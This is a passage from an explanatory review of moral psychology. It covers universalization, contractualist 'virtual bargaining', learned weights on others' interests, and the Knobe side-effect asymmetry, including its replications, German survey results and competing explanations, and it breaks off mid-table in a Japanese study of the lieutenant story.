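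Many people don't universalize even in stories like these. In another experiment, participants judged John's act six times, with a different number of interested people each time. Of the participants, 55% always found it acceptable and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers, and their approval fell mostly around the number at which the fish would start to suffer. Children aged four to eleven also showed some sign of universalizing when they judged whether a boy could take a stone from a path. Most gave the same answer whether or not other children wanted stones too, but 26 of the 37 who changed their answer did so in the direction the model predicts.

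### What would the other person agree to?

If you are hungry and a colleague keeps granola bars in her desk, you are more likely to ask yourself whether she would mind you taking one than to imagine everyone feeling free to do so, which doesn't help much here. According to *contractualism*, a family of theories in moral philosophy, an act is permissible if the people it affects would agree to it, or to a rule that allows it.

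*When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge acts by imagining such a negotiation, called *virtual bargaining*. A rich stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the front door blue or demolishing the house. Each of 360 participants judged ten kinds of damage. The offer ranged from $100 to $1 million, but for some participants the stranger threatened to kill Hank's son instead of offering money. Another 100 people said how much money someone would want before allowing each kind of damage.

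People approved more when the stranger offered more, and less when the damage called for more compensation. A rule against touching other people's property can't explain why the offer matters. But about 60% of participants judged every case they saw impermissible, as such a rule implies.

The others may have rated the acts by comparing the money with the damage, without imagining a negotiation, so the researchers also asked how much Hank owed his neighbour. If the two had bargained, they might have settled on the cost of repairs or on an even split. Someone who only wants the money to do the most good should favour an even split whether Hank painted the mailbox or smashed the windows. Someone who thinks Hank should care about his neighbour, but less than about himself, has a reason to favour paying for the damage but not an even split. According to Levine and colleagues, virtual bargaining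 fits people's judgments best, though they note that a mixture of the two rival views would make the same predictions.

In every version, Hank damages the property as a means of getting the money or saving his son. A model based only on whether he intended the damage can't explain why a larger offer makes the damage more acceptable. People may assume that Hank will share a million dollars with his neighbour, and so doesn't intend to leave the neighbour worse off. But then they need to know what the neighbour would accept before they can tell whether Hank intends harm.

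*Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to much of moral judgment. On this account, everyone affected would ideally negotiate, but this usually takes too much time and effort. People therefore imagine the negotiation, follow rules that stand in for past agreements, or add up everyone's interests using weights they have settled on. *Resource-rational moral judgment* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this. The higher the stakes, the more people reasoned a case through instead of following a general rule. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same approach for AI systems.

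Bargaining can lead to a different result from maximizing the total benefit. Suppose two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second produces the largest total, $20, but the first person has no reason to agree. A standard solution from the mathematician John Nash maximizes the *product* of the two gains. Each person then gets five tokens, worth $5 to the first and $10 to the second.

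The theory has trouble with exploitation. A worker with no better option may agree to terrible pay, and both sides gain from the deal, but many people still think it is wrong. Levine and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that they can't explain why people condemn acts with no victim. Mullen and Bauman (2026) argued in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism* that the theory is mainly about fairness and leaves out concerns such as loyalty and purity. They add that real negotiators overestimate how fair their own position is and how far others will agree with them, so imagined bargains are likely to favour whoever imagines them. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd adds judgments about animals and people not yet born to the list of difficulties. The theory's proponents replied in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational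 contractualism* that the commentaries had helped to clarify the theory's limitations, and they used the commentaries to revise it.

Contractualism also has difficulty with the loop track. If six people didn't know which of them would be alone on the side track, they would all want the passer-by to throw the switch, because each would have a five in six chance of being saved. The same is true on the loop, yet people approve less of throwing the switch there. A contractualist could reply that people have good reason to agree on a general rule against using others' bodies, even if it gives the wrong answer on the loop. That reply is plausible, but people applying the rule would still have to judge whether a harm is a means or a side effect.

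### Whose interests count, and how much?

Universalization and bargaining both depend on how much weight each person's interests get. So does the 2015 formula, whose authors simply assumed that Hank's brother might count as 30 strangers. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model how people could learn such weights. They suggest that people value others according to a few principles, each with its own weight:

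weight on another person = personal feeling + total weight of the principles that apply to that person

The principles cover relatives, members of one's own group, everyone, people with whom one has a cooperative relationship, and members of a wider cooperative community, and there is a separate weight for oneself. Suppose a woman gives a weight of 0.4 to relatives, 0.2 to her group and 0.1 to everyone, and we leave personal feelings aside. Her brother falls under all three principles, so his weights add up to 0.7, while a stranger from another group gets 0.1. She would save her brother over six such strangers, but she would save eight of them over him.

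A child who sees her choose can infer these weights with Bayes' rule, much as an observer infers a goal from a route. In the model, the child also assumes that people in the same group have similar weights, so a few observations of one member help to predict the others. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated 20 agents in two groups and a learner who saw up to 2,000 of their choices, mostly those made by its relatives and its own group. The learner quickly worked out what its relatives and its own group valued but remained unsure about the other group.

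A child who has learned what other people value still has to form her own values. The model assumes that learners do this by moving towards the values of people they care about and by adjusting their principles to fit their feelings about particular individuals. The first process alone would only average the values a society already has, but the second can produce new ones, as when someone befriends a member of a group she used to disregard and comes to value the whole group more. The simulation shows that the weights can be learned from limited evidence, but it isn't evidence that children learn them this way.

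### Effort and causation

Sosa and colleagues used animations in which an agent pushes someone into a fireball that the victim can't see. Earlier researchers had explained moral judgments of such scenes by visual features, such as how far the agent travels to do the harm. Sosa and colleagues propose that people use these features to infer how much the agent wanted the harm. An early version of their model measures this by physical effort:

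badness ∝ total effort the agent spends on bringing about the harm

This would explain why people judge a thief more harshly if he went to more trouble to steal the same wallet, as Julian Jara-Ettinger and others found in 2014. The model leaves out effort that doesn't serve the harm, such as running in circles first, so it needs an account of what the agent intended before it can add up the effort. Effort is only a lower limit on desire, since a murderer who only has to press a button may want his victim dead as much as one who has to chase him. The model is also about how badly people think of the agent, which is not quite the same as whether they find the act permissible.

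The way an agent causes harm may matter even when the intention stays the same. Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich argued in 2007 that people object less when an agent redirects a threat towards a victim than when the agent moves the victim into its path. Throwing a bomb at one person to save several seems less bad than throwing the person onto the bomb. But the second agent also uses the victim's body as a means, so the two cases differ in intention as well as causation. Acts and omissions separate these factors better, because someone who wants his rival dead could either hold him under water or watch him drown. Levine, Chater and colleagues list the difference between acts and omissions among those that affect moral judgments.

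The clearest evidence that causation matters apart from intention comes from punishment. In Cushman's stories, whether harm occurred mattered much more for punishment than for permissibility. As Kupfer and colleagues describe his explanation, people use one process to judge how wrong an act was, based on the agent's state of mind, and another to identify who caused the harm, which adds to blame and punishment. This would also explain why people judge a failed attempt to harm someone to be as wrong as a successful one.

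### When states of mind count for less

People don't always give the same weight to what an agent meant. They judge accidental harm more harshly while doing a second task, though they still recognize it as an accident. People also judge accidents more harshly when the results are grave. The law sometimes disregards state of mind too. Many places used to excuse a dog's owner for the first bite, on the assumption that the owner couldn't have known the dog was dangerous, but now hold the owner liable regardless of what the owner knew. Kupfer and colleagues think that people ignore states of mind when these are hard to establish or when deterring harm matters more. Most of this evidence is about blame, punishment and liability, so it doesn't show that people find a careful act impermissible because it turned out badly.

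Early studies found that intent made less difference to judgments of purity violations, such as breaking a taboo about food or sex, than to judgments of harmful acts. More recent studies gave participants matching information about intent for both kinds of act and found no such difference, even in Iran, where purity is an important moral concern. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the earlier view came from confusing disgust with moral judgment. A stabbing is horrifying to see even if it was an accident, but our moral judgment of the person with the knife depends heavily on whether they meant to do it.

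Culture seems to affect how much a person's state of mind counts in moral judgment. In 2016, Clark Barrett and others compared ten societies. People in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine paid more attention to states of mind than people in eight small-scale societies, where kinship ties are dense and life is more collective. One possible reason is that working out who means well is less useful to people who can't choose whom they deal with. But the answers varied from story to story within every society. Turkana cattle raiders in East Africa, for instance, discuss a man's motives, such as cowardice, before they punish him for deserting a raid.

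Most of the experiments on trolleys, fishing hooks and blue houses recruited Americans, often online, so a model that fits their results may overstate how much intention matters elsewhere. People in some societies could also care whether harm was accidental but not whether it was a means or a side effect.

### How much can intention explain?

How much intention affects permissibility judgments depends on which stories researchers choose, so no single percentage can describe it. In Cushman's stories, the agent's state of mind explained most of the variation in permissibility, but expecting the harm mattered more than wanting it. In the trolley experiments that varied Hank's aim, the numbers of people saved and killed mattered more than his aim. In the fishing and tour-boat stories, approval differed by 29 to 42 percentage points even though John's intention stayed the same.

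An intention-based model should work best when several acts cause the same serious harm and differ in why the agent caused it. It can help to explain why people object more to sending the trolley onto the loop track than onto the side track, and why they are suspicious of a man who kills five people to save one. It can't explain why a fisherman shouldn't use a hook that does no harm when he alone uses it. Other theories must also supply some of its inputs, such as how much a brother counts and whether a neighbour who gets half a million dollars for a blue house has been harmed.

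It isn't clear how people combine intention with these other considerations. The 2015 formula adds intentions and lives together, which implies that a bad aim lowers approval by the same amount however many people the act saves. Universalization might not combine with intention in this way. To test this, researchers could give John a second possible motive, such as wanting to spoil the lake for a rival, and separately vary whether the others want the hook. If the effects add, his bad motive should lower approval about equally whether or not the others want the hook. But some people may already find his act impermissible when the others want it, and then his motive would have less effect on their judgment.

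## How large is the difference between harmful and helpful side effects?

The models described so far use an agent's intentions to explain moral judgments. Moral judgments also seem to influence whether people use the word "intentionally". People are far more likely to say that someone brought about a side effect intentionally if the side effect is bad. Researchers call this the side-effect asymmetry, or the Knobe effect, after the philosopher who published it in 2003.

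### The chairman and the lieutenant

Philosophers had disagreed about whether anyone can bring about a side effect intentionally. Alfred Mele's analysis at the time ruled this out, while Michael Bratman's allowed it. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read one of two versions of a story and answer questions about it.

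In the first version, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the harm and only wants profit. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. The second version is the same, except that the programme helps the environment. Of the people who read the first version, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally.

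To check that this result wasn't specific to companies and pollution, Knobe gave 42 other people a military story. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill because he wants to capture it, and says he doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. In one version, the move puts them in the enemy's line of fire, and some of them die. In the other, it takes them out of the line of fire and saves them. In the harmful version, 77% of participants said the lieutenant intentionally put the soldiers in danger, while in the helpful version only 30% said he intentionally took them out of it.

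Participants also rated from 0 to 6 how much blame or praise the agent deserved. Across the two stories, blame averaged 4.8 when he did harm and praise averaged 1.4 when he helped. The more blame or praise participants gave, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional (a correlation of 0.53).

These answers are hard to reconcile with the five-component account of intentional action. The chairman believes that the programme will affect the environment and is aware of what he is doing, but he neither wants nor intends to affect it. The account therefore implies that he neither harms nor helps the environment intentionally. If foresight were enough, both the harm and the help would be intentional. The counterfactual test doesn't distinguish the two versions either, because the chairman would start the programme even if it had no effect on the environment. Cova (2012) writes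 in *On Doing Things Intentionally* that moral considerations seem to matter in addition to the five components.

A model based only on the agent's aims cannot explain the difference if it treats those aims as the same in both versions. In 1997, Knobe and Malle had concluded that people call an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to bring it about. Knobe later thought this conclusion had been too hasty, and Mele gave up his own view after seeing an early version of the paper.

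### Larger samples

Knobe questioned people in one park on one day, which is weak evidence for claims about an ordinary concept. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the study, both published in 2018 and both successful. In the larger one, laboratories in many countries gave the chairman story to almost 8,000 people, who rated how intentional the side effect was on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.34 for harm and 2.17 for help, a difference of 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in Knobe's experiment. Replications of psychology experiments more often find a smaller effect than the original.

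These studies still relied on people who were easy to recruit. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, instead used a random sample of people in private households in Germany. They added a slightly shortened chairman story to a long-running national survey and analysed the answers of 2,295 people, about half of whom read each version.

| Study | Harm: intentional | Help: intentional | Difference in percentage points |
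|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe, lieutenant | 77% | 30% | 47 |
| Knobe, chairman | 82% | 23% | 59 |
| German sample, chairman | 90.5% | 7.5% | 83 |

No earlier study of the chairman story found a higher figure for harm, and only one found a lower figure for help. About half of the earlier estimates were too imprecise to rule out the German figures, so some of the differences between studies may be due to chance.

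On a scale from 1 to 6, the Germans gave the chairman 5.18 for blame and 2.44 for praise. People who said he acted intentionally blamed or praised him more, but that doesn't account for the whole difference. Those who said he did not harm the environment intentionally still gave him 3.70 for blame, while those who said he did not help it intentionally gave him 2.32 for praise.

The survey also covered participants' lives and personalities. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues estimated how much the gap between harm and help differed between groups, holding other characteristics constant.

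| Group | Compared with | Change in the gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation immigrants | People without a migration background | 20 narrower |
| People with children under nine | People without children in the household | 13 narrower |
| Members of a religious community | People with no religious affiliation | 7 narrower |
| Women | Men | 5 wider |
| People in managerial positions | Other people | 11 wider |

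None of the five personality traits in the survey, such as extraversion and agreeableness, made a detectable difference. The researchers had no firm predictions about the characteristics they tested and did not correct for testing so many, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The evidence for gender is the weakest. Migration background, managerial position and having children met a stricter statistical threshold, but gender and religion did not.

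Second-generation immigrants answered much like people without a migration background. The researchers think this could be because moral norms or language skills change as people settle in a country. If language is the reason, some first-generation immigrants may have understood the German word *absichtlich* ("intentionally") differently.

All these differences are small compared with the effect of whether the side effect was harmful or helpful. The researchers estimated that the asymmetry would be weakest among male first-generation immigrants who belonged to a religious community and had young children. Even in this group, 71% would call the harm intentional and 43% would call the help intentional. The estimated asymmetry was strongest among women in managerial positions who had no migration background or religious affiliation, where the figures were 97% and 1%. Few people in the sample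 belonged to such narrow groups, so these estimates depend heavily on the statistical model.

### Children and other cultures

Knobe and Burra mention a study that found the asymmetry in four-year-olds. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, it also appears in people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area crucial for emotional responses.

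Knobe and Burra tested whether the difference depends on the English word "intentionally". The word comes from "intention", which may encourage English-speaking philosophers to assume that the two concepts are connected. The corresponding Hindi word, *jaan-bujhkar*, comes from *jaan*, "to know". Knobe and Burra translated the chairman story and gave it to 61 Hindi speakers at student events at Princeton and Yale. Of those asked about *jaan-bujhkar*, 75% said that the chairman harmed the environment *jaan-bujhkar*, but only 14% said that he helped it *jaan-bujhkar*.

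If the origin of the word determined its use, Hindi speakers should also have applied *jaan-bujhkar* to the helpful side effect, since 90% of those asked said that the chairman knew about it. The result is good evidence against the idea that the form of the English word explains the asymmetry. It is weaker evidence about culture, because the participants lived in the United States and most of them presumably used English every day.

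A recent study, *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, reports that none of its stories showed the asymmetry Knobe had found. Rasouli Manesh wrote eight stories with harmful side effects and eight with helpful ones, and gave each to 26 Iranian university students, 416 in total.

The number of students per story doesn't explain this, since Knobe found a clear difference in the lieutenant story with about 21 people per version. A bigger concern is the statistical analysis, which used one chi-square test for the harmful stories and another for the helpful ones. Both results were significant, but separate tests can't show whether students called harm intentional more often than help.

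The stories were also new, so the result could be due to the stories, the students or the translation of "intentionally". Testing Iranians on the chairman story would be more informative. The study is still a reason for caution, particularly alongside the weaker asymmetry among first-generation immigrants in Germany. The asymmetry is widespread, but nobody has shown that it is universal.

### Changing the question

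The large differences all come from asking whether the agent acted *intentionally*. In Knobe's *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, a follow-up to the 2003 paper, 63 people each read one version of the chairman story. Some answered whether he had harmed or helped the environment intentionally, and others whether it had been his *intention* to do so. The table also includes the results for the two Hindi words.

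| Question about the chairman | Harm: yes | Help: yes |
|---|---|---|
| Did he do it "intentionally"? | 87% | 20% |
| Was it his "intention"? | 29% | 0% |
| Did he do it *jaan-bujhkar*? | 75% | 14% |
| Did he *jaan* (know) it would happen? | 80% | 90% |

Most people say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but few say that harming it was his intention. To see whether people would notice a conflict, the philosopher Hugh McCann put both questions on the same questionnaire. The gap grew slightly, with 80% saying "intentionally" and 12% saying that it was his intention. People evidently don't see a contradiction. This supports treating the two judgments as separate, and suggests that a model of what agents intend could correctly classify the harm as unintended even though most people say the chairman acted intentionally.

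There may be a small asymmetry even for "intention", but its size is very uncertain because the 29% was only about five of 17 people, compared with none of 16 for the helpful side effect.

Knobe also tried to measure the judgment without using the word "intentionally". If a man trips on his way to the fridge, it sounds wrong to say that he tripped in order to get a beer, because he didn't trip intentionally. Whether people accept the phrase "in order to" should therefore show whether they regard an act as intentional. Knobe asked 77 people how right it sounded to say that the chairman harmed, or helped, the environment in order to increase profits. On a scale from −3 (wrong) to 3 (right), the average was 0.6 for harm and −1 for help.

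The difference is in the expected direction but is only about 0.6 standard deviations, less than half of what Knobe found for "intentionally". The average for harm is also not far above the midpoint. People may have hesitated because the sentence, taken literally, describes the harm as a means of increasing profits, which it isn't in the story.

*Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* found that people rarely choose "intentionally" when they can say "knowingly" instead. The figure of 82% or 90% therefore describes how people answer a yes-or-no question, not whether they would have used the word "intentionally" themselves to describe what the chairman did.

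People can also give quite different answers about the same event depending on how it is described. In a story by Thomas Nadelhoffer, which involves luck rather than a side effect, a man throws a die, and because it lands on six, a bomb goes off and kills Smith. When asked about the killing, 87.5% of participants called it intentional, but when asked about throwing a six, only 55% did.

### Harm without wrongdoing

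The asymmetry also appears when nothing morally bad happens, which suggests that it isn't simply about morality. Edouard Machery tested this with a story about Joe, who wants the largest drink in a shop. In one version, the cashier tells him that the drink comes in a commemorative cup, and in the other that the price has gone up by a dollar. Joe doesn't care about either and buys the drink. Feltz reports in *The Knobe Effect* that 95% of participants said Joe paid the extra dollar intentionally, but 55% said he did *not* get the cup intentionally.

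The difference is large even though nobody does anything wrong, but Feltz doubts that the story involves side effects, and notes that Machery shares this doubt. Joe pays the dollar as a means of getting the drink, so he intends to pay it, and the five-component account correctly predicts that people will call the payment intentional. Getting the cup is also hardly a separate event from buying the drink.

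In a better case from Mark Phelan and Hagop Sarkissian, the president of a company wants to increase sales in Massachusetts, and knows but doesn't care that his plan will reduce sales in New Jersey. The lost sales are a genuine side effect. Most participants said that he intentionally lowered sales in New Jersey, even though most also said that lowering them wasn't bad.

A bad side effect can also seem less intentional when the agent regrets it. In a study by Steven Sverdlik, Jones mows his lawn early in the morning, knowing that this will wake his neighbours. People called waking them less intentional when the story said he was sorry. In another of Nadelhoffer's stories, a thief drives off with someone clinging to his car, and the person falls and dies. Only 37% of participants said that the thief killed the person intentionally when the person was a policeman trying to stop him, and 10%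 when the person was a carjacker. The 82% for the chairman is therefore not typical of all harmful side effects.

The asymmetry also appears when agents break non-moral rules, and it can appear even when breaking the rule is morally better. Maćkiewicz, Kuś and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Side-Effect Effect*, list studies of aesthetic, legal and conventional norms. In one of Knobe's legal stories, set in Nazi Germany, complying with a law would send people to concentration camps, and breaking it might save them. People were more willing to say that the agent broke the law intentionally than that he complied with it intentionally.

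The asymmetry extends beyond side effects. *Unconsidered intentional actions* describes evidence that moral considerations also affect whether people call an agent's *means* intentional, even though the agent intends the means in both the good and the bad case.

### What the chairman knew and wanted

In 2010, James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter found that people are more inclined to say the chairman *knew* about the programme's effect on the environment when it was harmful, even though the vice-president tells him about the effect in both versions of the story. Maćkiewicz and colleagues combined 98 such comparisons, involving 12,568 people, and found an average difference of 0.64 standard deviations. The average was 0.85 in the 16 comparisons that used the chairman story or a direct translation of it. The asymmetry for knowledge is thus at most about half as large as the one for "intentionally"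 in the 2018 replication.

Studies with small samples tended to report larger differences, which may mean that some small studies with weaker results were never published. Correcting for this lowers the overall average to 0.52, so the asymmetry for knowledge seems real but somewhat smaller than the published results suggest. It was weaker for non-moral norms and when participants judged what an onlooker knew instead of what the agent knew (0.31). Knobe and Burra's Hindi speakers showed no sign of it, but only 20 of them answered the question about knowing, and one person accounts for the difference between 80% and 90%.

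Researchers have found similar asymmetries in judgments about what agents believe and what they want. The argument from the original experiment against the five-component account assumes that people think the chairman has the same state of mind in both versions. If they think he was surer of the harm than of the help, or more willing to see it happen, they may be applying the same concept to states of mind they see as different.

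### The people who don't show the asymmetry

In Germany, 90.5% of those who read the harmful version said that the chairman acted intentionally, and 92.5% of those who read the helpful version said that he did not. Each person read only one version, so we can't say exactly how many would show the asymmetry by giving both answers. But if these percentages hold for the whole group, at least 83% would, because 90.5 + 92.5 − 100 = 83. For Knobe's participants in the park, the same calculation gives at least 59%.

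These numbers are much higher than in Nichols and Ulatowski's study, where everyone judged both versions and about a third showed the asymmetry. The difference seems more likely to come from judging both versions than from unusual participants. Someone who has just said that the chairman didn't help the environment intentionally, because he didn't care about it, may see that the same reason applies to the harm.

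Feltz describes a study by Cushman and Mele in which participants judged 16 stories, most of them about morally neutral or good outcomes. They gave the harmful chairman story much higher intentionality ratings when it was among the first four than when it was among the last five. The size of the asymmetry therefore depends on what people have been thinking about as well as on who they are, so the German figures are best read as measuring people's first reactions to a single story.

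## Why do people call harmful side effects intentional?

Researchers have proposed at least six explanations for the side-effect asymmetry. They disagree most deeply about whether people who call the chairman's harm intentional are using the word correctly. People are using it correctly if their concept of intentional action, applied to the facts of the story, implies that he harmed the environment intentionally. If something such as anger leads them to an answer that their concept doesn't support, they are making an error, and a model of the concept should not reproduce it. The model should reproduce the asymmetry only if it reflects correct use of the word.

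| Why people call the harm intentional | What the asymmetry would then be |
|---|---|
| People ought to oppose harm, so indifference to it counts as being for it | Competent use, with norms setting the standard |
| Breaking a norm reveals more about the agent's mind than following one | Competent use, with norms serving only as evidence |
| The agent ignored a reason not to act | Competent use, with a concept that covers ignored reasons |
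| The agent accepted the harm as the cost of a benefit | Competent only if accepted costs count as intentional |
| People want to blame the agent | An error of judgment |
| People don't want to seem to excuse the agent | A misleading answer, since people don't believe what they say |

### Indifference as a kind of support

Pettit and Knobe, in *The Pervasive Impact of Moral Judgment*, argue that people place an agent's attitude to an outcome on a scale from strongly against to strongly for. People call the outcome intentional if the attitude is at least slightly more favorable than a default, which depends on what attitude the agent ought to have. Similarly, coffee at room temperature seems cold but beer at the same temperature seems warm, because we compare each drink with the temperature it should have.

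Suppose attitudes run from −10 (against) to 10 (for), and the chairman's indifference puts him at 0. If the default for helping the environment is 3, his attitude is below it, so he doesn't count as helping intentionally. If the default for harming the environment is −3, the same indifference is above it, on the "for" side, so he counts as harming it intentionally.

On this account, other words for favouring an outcome should show the same asymmetry as "intentionally", and words for opposing an outcome should show the reverse. The table gives average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, in several small studies that Pettit and Knobe ran or reviewed.

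| What the agent did or felt about the side effect | Harmful | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Decided to bring it about | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Advocated it | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Was in favour of it | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Had a desire to bring it about | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Was opposed to it | 2.3 | 3.4 |

In the last row, a chief executive rejects a policy because it would reduce profits. The policy would also harm the environment in one version and help it in the other, but he doesn't care about either effect. People were more willing to say that he opposed helping than that he opposed harming, as the account predicts. They also blamed him more for rejecting the helpful policy (3.6 against 2.7). With 56 participants, the difference in blame could be due to chance, but the evidence for the difference in "opposed" ratings is only slightly stronger. Blame could therefore have influenced people's answers about what he opposed.

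One of Pettit and Knobe's own experiments is evidence against their hypothesis, which they expected someone to refute. A man presses random keys to defuse a bomb, or in another version to detonate it, knowing that his chance of success is one in ten million. Participants agreed equally strongly in both versions that he *wanted* to succeed, but they agreed more that he *intended* to detonate the bomb (5.6) than that he intended to defuse it (3.8). Under the hypothesis, moving the default should make no difference here, because both men are so strongly in favour of the outcome.

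Hindriks raises a more basic objection in *Normativity in Action*. Acting intentionally is about the agent's frame of mind, but on Pettit and Knobe's account it also depends on a moral standard that the agent may know nothing about. Hindriks cites Knobe's story about a Nazi law that would send people to concentration camps. 81% of participants said that a chairman who didn't care about the law broke it intentionally, but only 30% said that he complied with it intentionally. Participants presumably thought that complying was much worse, so if their moral views set the default, they should have been more likely to call complying intentional.

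Knobe has suggested that the influence comes from a fast, unconscious reaction, which can differ from what people think on reflection. For example, they might react badly to lawbreaking even when they approve of it. This would defend the account but make it hard to test without an independent measure of the reaction.

### What breaking a norm reveals

*Norms inform mental state ascriptions* (Uttich and Lombrozo, 2010) argues that we learn more about people when they break a norm than when they follow it. A norm gives everyone a reason to conform, so conforming tells us little about a particular person, while breaking the norm shows that something else mattered more to them. For example, we don't conclude that a graduation speaker loves wearing gowns, but someone who wears a gown to a café must have another reason for it.

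Observers in the inverse planning studies reason about trade-offs in much the same way. By starting the harmful programme, the chairman shows that he values the environment less than the profit. Starting the helpful one requires no sacrifice, so observers can't tell from it how much he values the environment. People would then be applying one concept to two different states of mind.

If this is right, the norms that apply to the agent should affect whether people call a side effect intentional, even when the outcome stays the same. Uttich and Lombrozo tested this with a story about a programme that has a 25% chance of harming the environment. The industry's standard allows a risk of up to 45% in one version and up to 5% in the other, and the harm occurs in both. Other stories used mere conventions, such as one that a product should be darker than blue. Across all the stories, 300 students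 judged side effects more intentional when the agent broke the norm.

For the environmental story alone, the difference was too small to detect, so the researchers repeated that part of the experiment with 431 people. The average ratings were 4.96 when the chairman broke the standard and 4.42 when he kept to it, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 1.75 in the large replication of Knobe's study. Uttich and Lombrozo point out that harming the environment breaks a more general norm in both versions, which would reduce the effect of the industry's standard on the ratings.

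In a second experiment, the researchers reversed the norms. Bob works for a supervillain who expects his henchmen to do as much evil as possible. He robs a bank with a neurotoxin that, as a side effect, worsens the townspeople's health in one version and improves it in another. In the superhero condition, participants showed the usual asymmetry. In the villain condition it disappeared, and participants rated the helpful side effect as slightly more intentional, although they still thought that helping was good and harming was bad. The result counts against any account based only on the observer's own morality. But the researchers had told participants to answer as the villain's assistant, so some may have been playing the part.

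In a third experiment, 156 students predicted behaviour instead of judging intention. They expected more environmental harm in future from a chairman who had harmed the environment than from one who had helped it. Harm therefore seems more informative, but the experiment can't show that this is why people call it intentional.

The explanation also has a gap, because the chairman's choice shows that he cares little about the environment, which is different from wanting or intending to harm it. Uttich and Lombrozo suggest that caring so little may be enough for people to treat the desire and intention components as satisfied. But when researchers asked people directly whether he had a desire to harm the environment, the average answer was below the midpoint of the scale.

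The results of later tests conflict. In *What matters when judging intentionality*, Papadopoulos and Hayes (2018) separately varied whether a side effect was good or bad and whether it broke a norm. People judged both good and bad side effects as more intentional when they broke a norm. They also saw these side effects more negatively, even when the norm was meant to be neutral, but the effect on judgments of intentionality remained after the researchers controlled for this.

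Papadopoulos (2024), in *What Can the Side-Effect Effect Teach Us about How Intentionality Is Attributed*, tried to change the norms by giving agents a psychiatric diagnosis. In one story, Arthur avoids a party, which upsets or pleases his girlfriend, and some participants read that he had an anxiety disorder. The diagnosis made no detectable difference to how intentional the side effects seemed, even when the story stated the relevant norms or the participants had some clinical expertise. Papadopoulos takes this as support for accounts based on moral judgment, but a diagnosis may change what people expect Arthur to do without changing what they think he ought to do. The finding is a bigger problem for Uttich and Lombrozo's further suggestion that merely unusual behaviour is informative in the same way.

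### Ignoring a reason

Hindriks starts from the difference between praise and blame. We praise people for a good effect only if they were aiming at it, but we can blame them for a harmful effect if they knew about it and didn't care. He thinks it is useful to have a concept that marks this kind of failure, and that "intentionally" does so. On his account, an agent brings about a side effect intentionally if the agent

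- expects the effect,
- believes that it is a reason not to act, and
- acts anyway because of not caring about it.

The chairman meets these conditions when he harms the environment. When he helps it, he doesn't meet them, because the reason he ignores is *in favour of* the programme. The Nazi law story also fits, if we assume its chairman sees breaking the law as something to avoid.

If people call a harm intentional because the agent ignored a reason to avoid it, they should do so less often when the agent takes the harm seriously. In a study by Malle and Steve Guglielmo, 87% said the indifferent chairman harmed the environment intentionally, compared with 40% for an executive who found the harm unfortunate. Phelan and Sarkissian tested a city planner who feels terrible that a plan to reduce pollution will put people out of work. Only 29% said the planner increased unemployment intentionally.

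These results count against Knobe's early view, on which people call a side effect intentional because it is bad. Hindriks presents them as evidence against Knobe, but Pettit and Knobe's newer account predicts the same drop, because regret moves an agent towards the "against" end of their scale.

Regret is also a problem for Hindriks's theory. In stories without a moral issue, such as the one about lower sales in New Jersey, people call a bad side effect intentional even when the agent minds it. To cover such cases, he adds that people can intentionally bring about an effect they dislike but accept. The regretful executive also dislikes but accepts the harm, yet most people say that he didn't cause it intentionally. Hindriks therefore needs something more to separate the two kinds of story. Phelan and Sarkissian also found two moral stories in which whether the agent cared made no significant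 difference.

### Harm as a price

Machery explains the asymmetry without appealing to morality. He thinks people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts in return for profit, like the extra dollar Joe pays for his drink, and that they consider such costs intentional. If he is right, the asymmetry should disappear when the agent doesn't see the bad effect as a cost.

Ron Mallon tested this with a story about a terrorist who wants to harm Americans. As a side effect, his plan will harm Australians in one version and help orphans in the other, and he considers both effects good. Participants said that he harmed the Australians intentionally but did not help the orphans intentionally. Neither effect is a drawback to him, so Machery's account can't explain the difference. The case is also a problem for Hindriks's account, because the terrorist doesn't see harming Australians as a reason to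 hold back. Uttich and Lombrozo defend their own account by replying that participants may have kept applying ordinary norms to him, since the story didn't specify any others.

Even the original story may not fit this explanation. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about the environment, so the harm isn't a drawback for him. People could be counting it as a drawback by ordinary standards instead of his, but then norms would explain much of why they call the harm intentional.

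### The wish to blame

Thomas Nadelhoffer and Mark Alicke attribute the asymmetry to bias. They argue that people react badly to what the chairman did, want to hold him responsible, and overstate how intentional it was to justify blaming him. In 2022, Cory Clark proposed an evolutionary reason for such a bias, the *blame efficiency hypothesis*. On this hypothesis, letting off someone whom blame would have deterred is a worse mistake than blaming someone it could not have deterred, so people evolved to err on the side of blame.

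Oda (2023) reasoned that a bias of this kind should grow with the harm, since letting someone off is then a more serious mistake. He gave Knobe's lieutenant story to Japanese adults and analysed the answers of the 258 who passed a comprehension check. None of the squad's ten soldiers died in the helpful version, while none, five or all ten died in the three harmful versions. Participants rated intentionality and praise or blame from 0 to 8.

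| Version | Median intentionality | Median praise or blame |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, none died | 7 | 6 |
| Harmful, five died | 8 | 7 |
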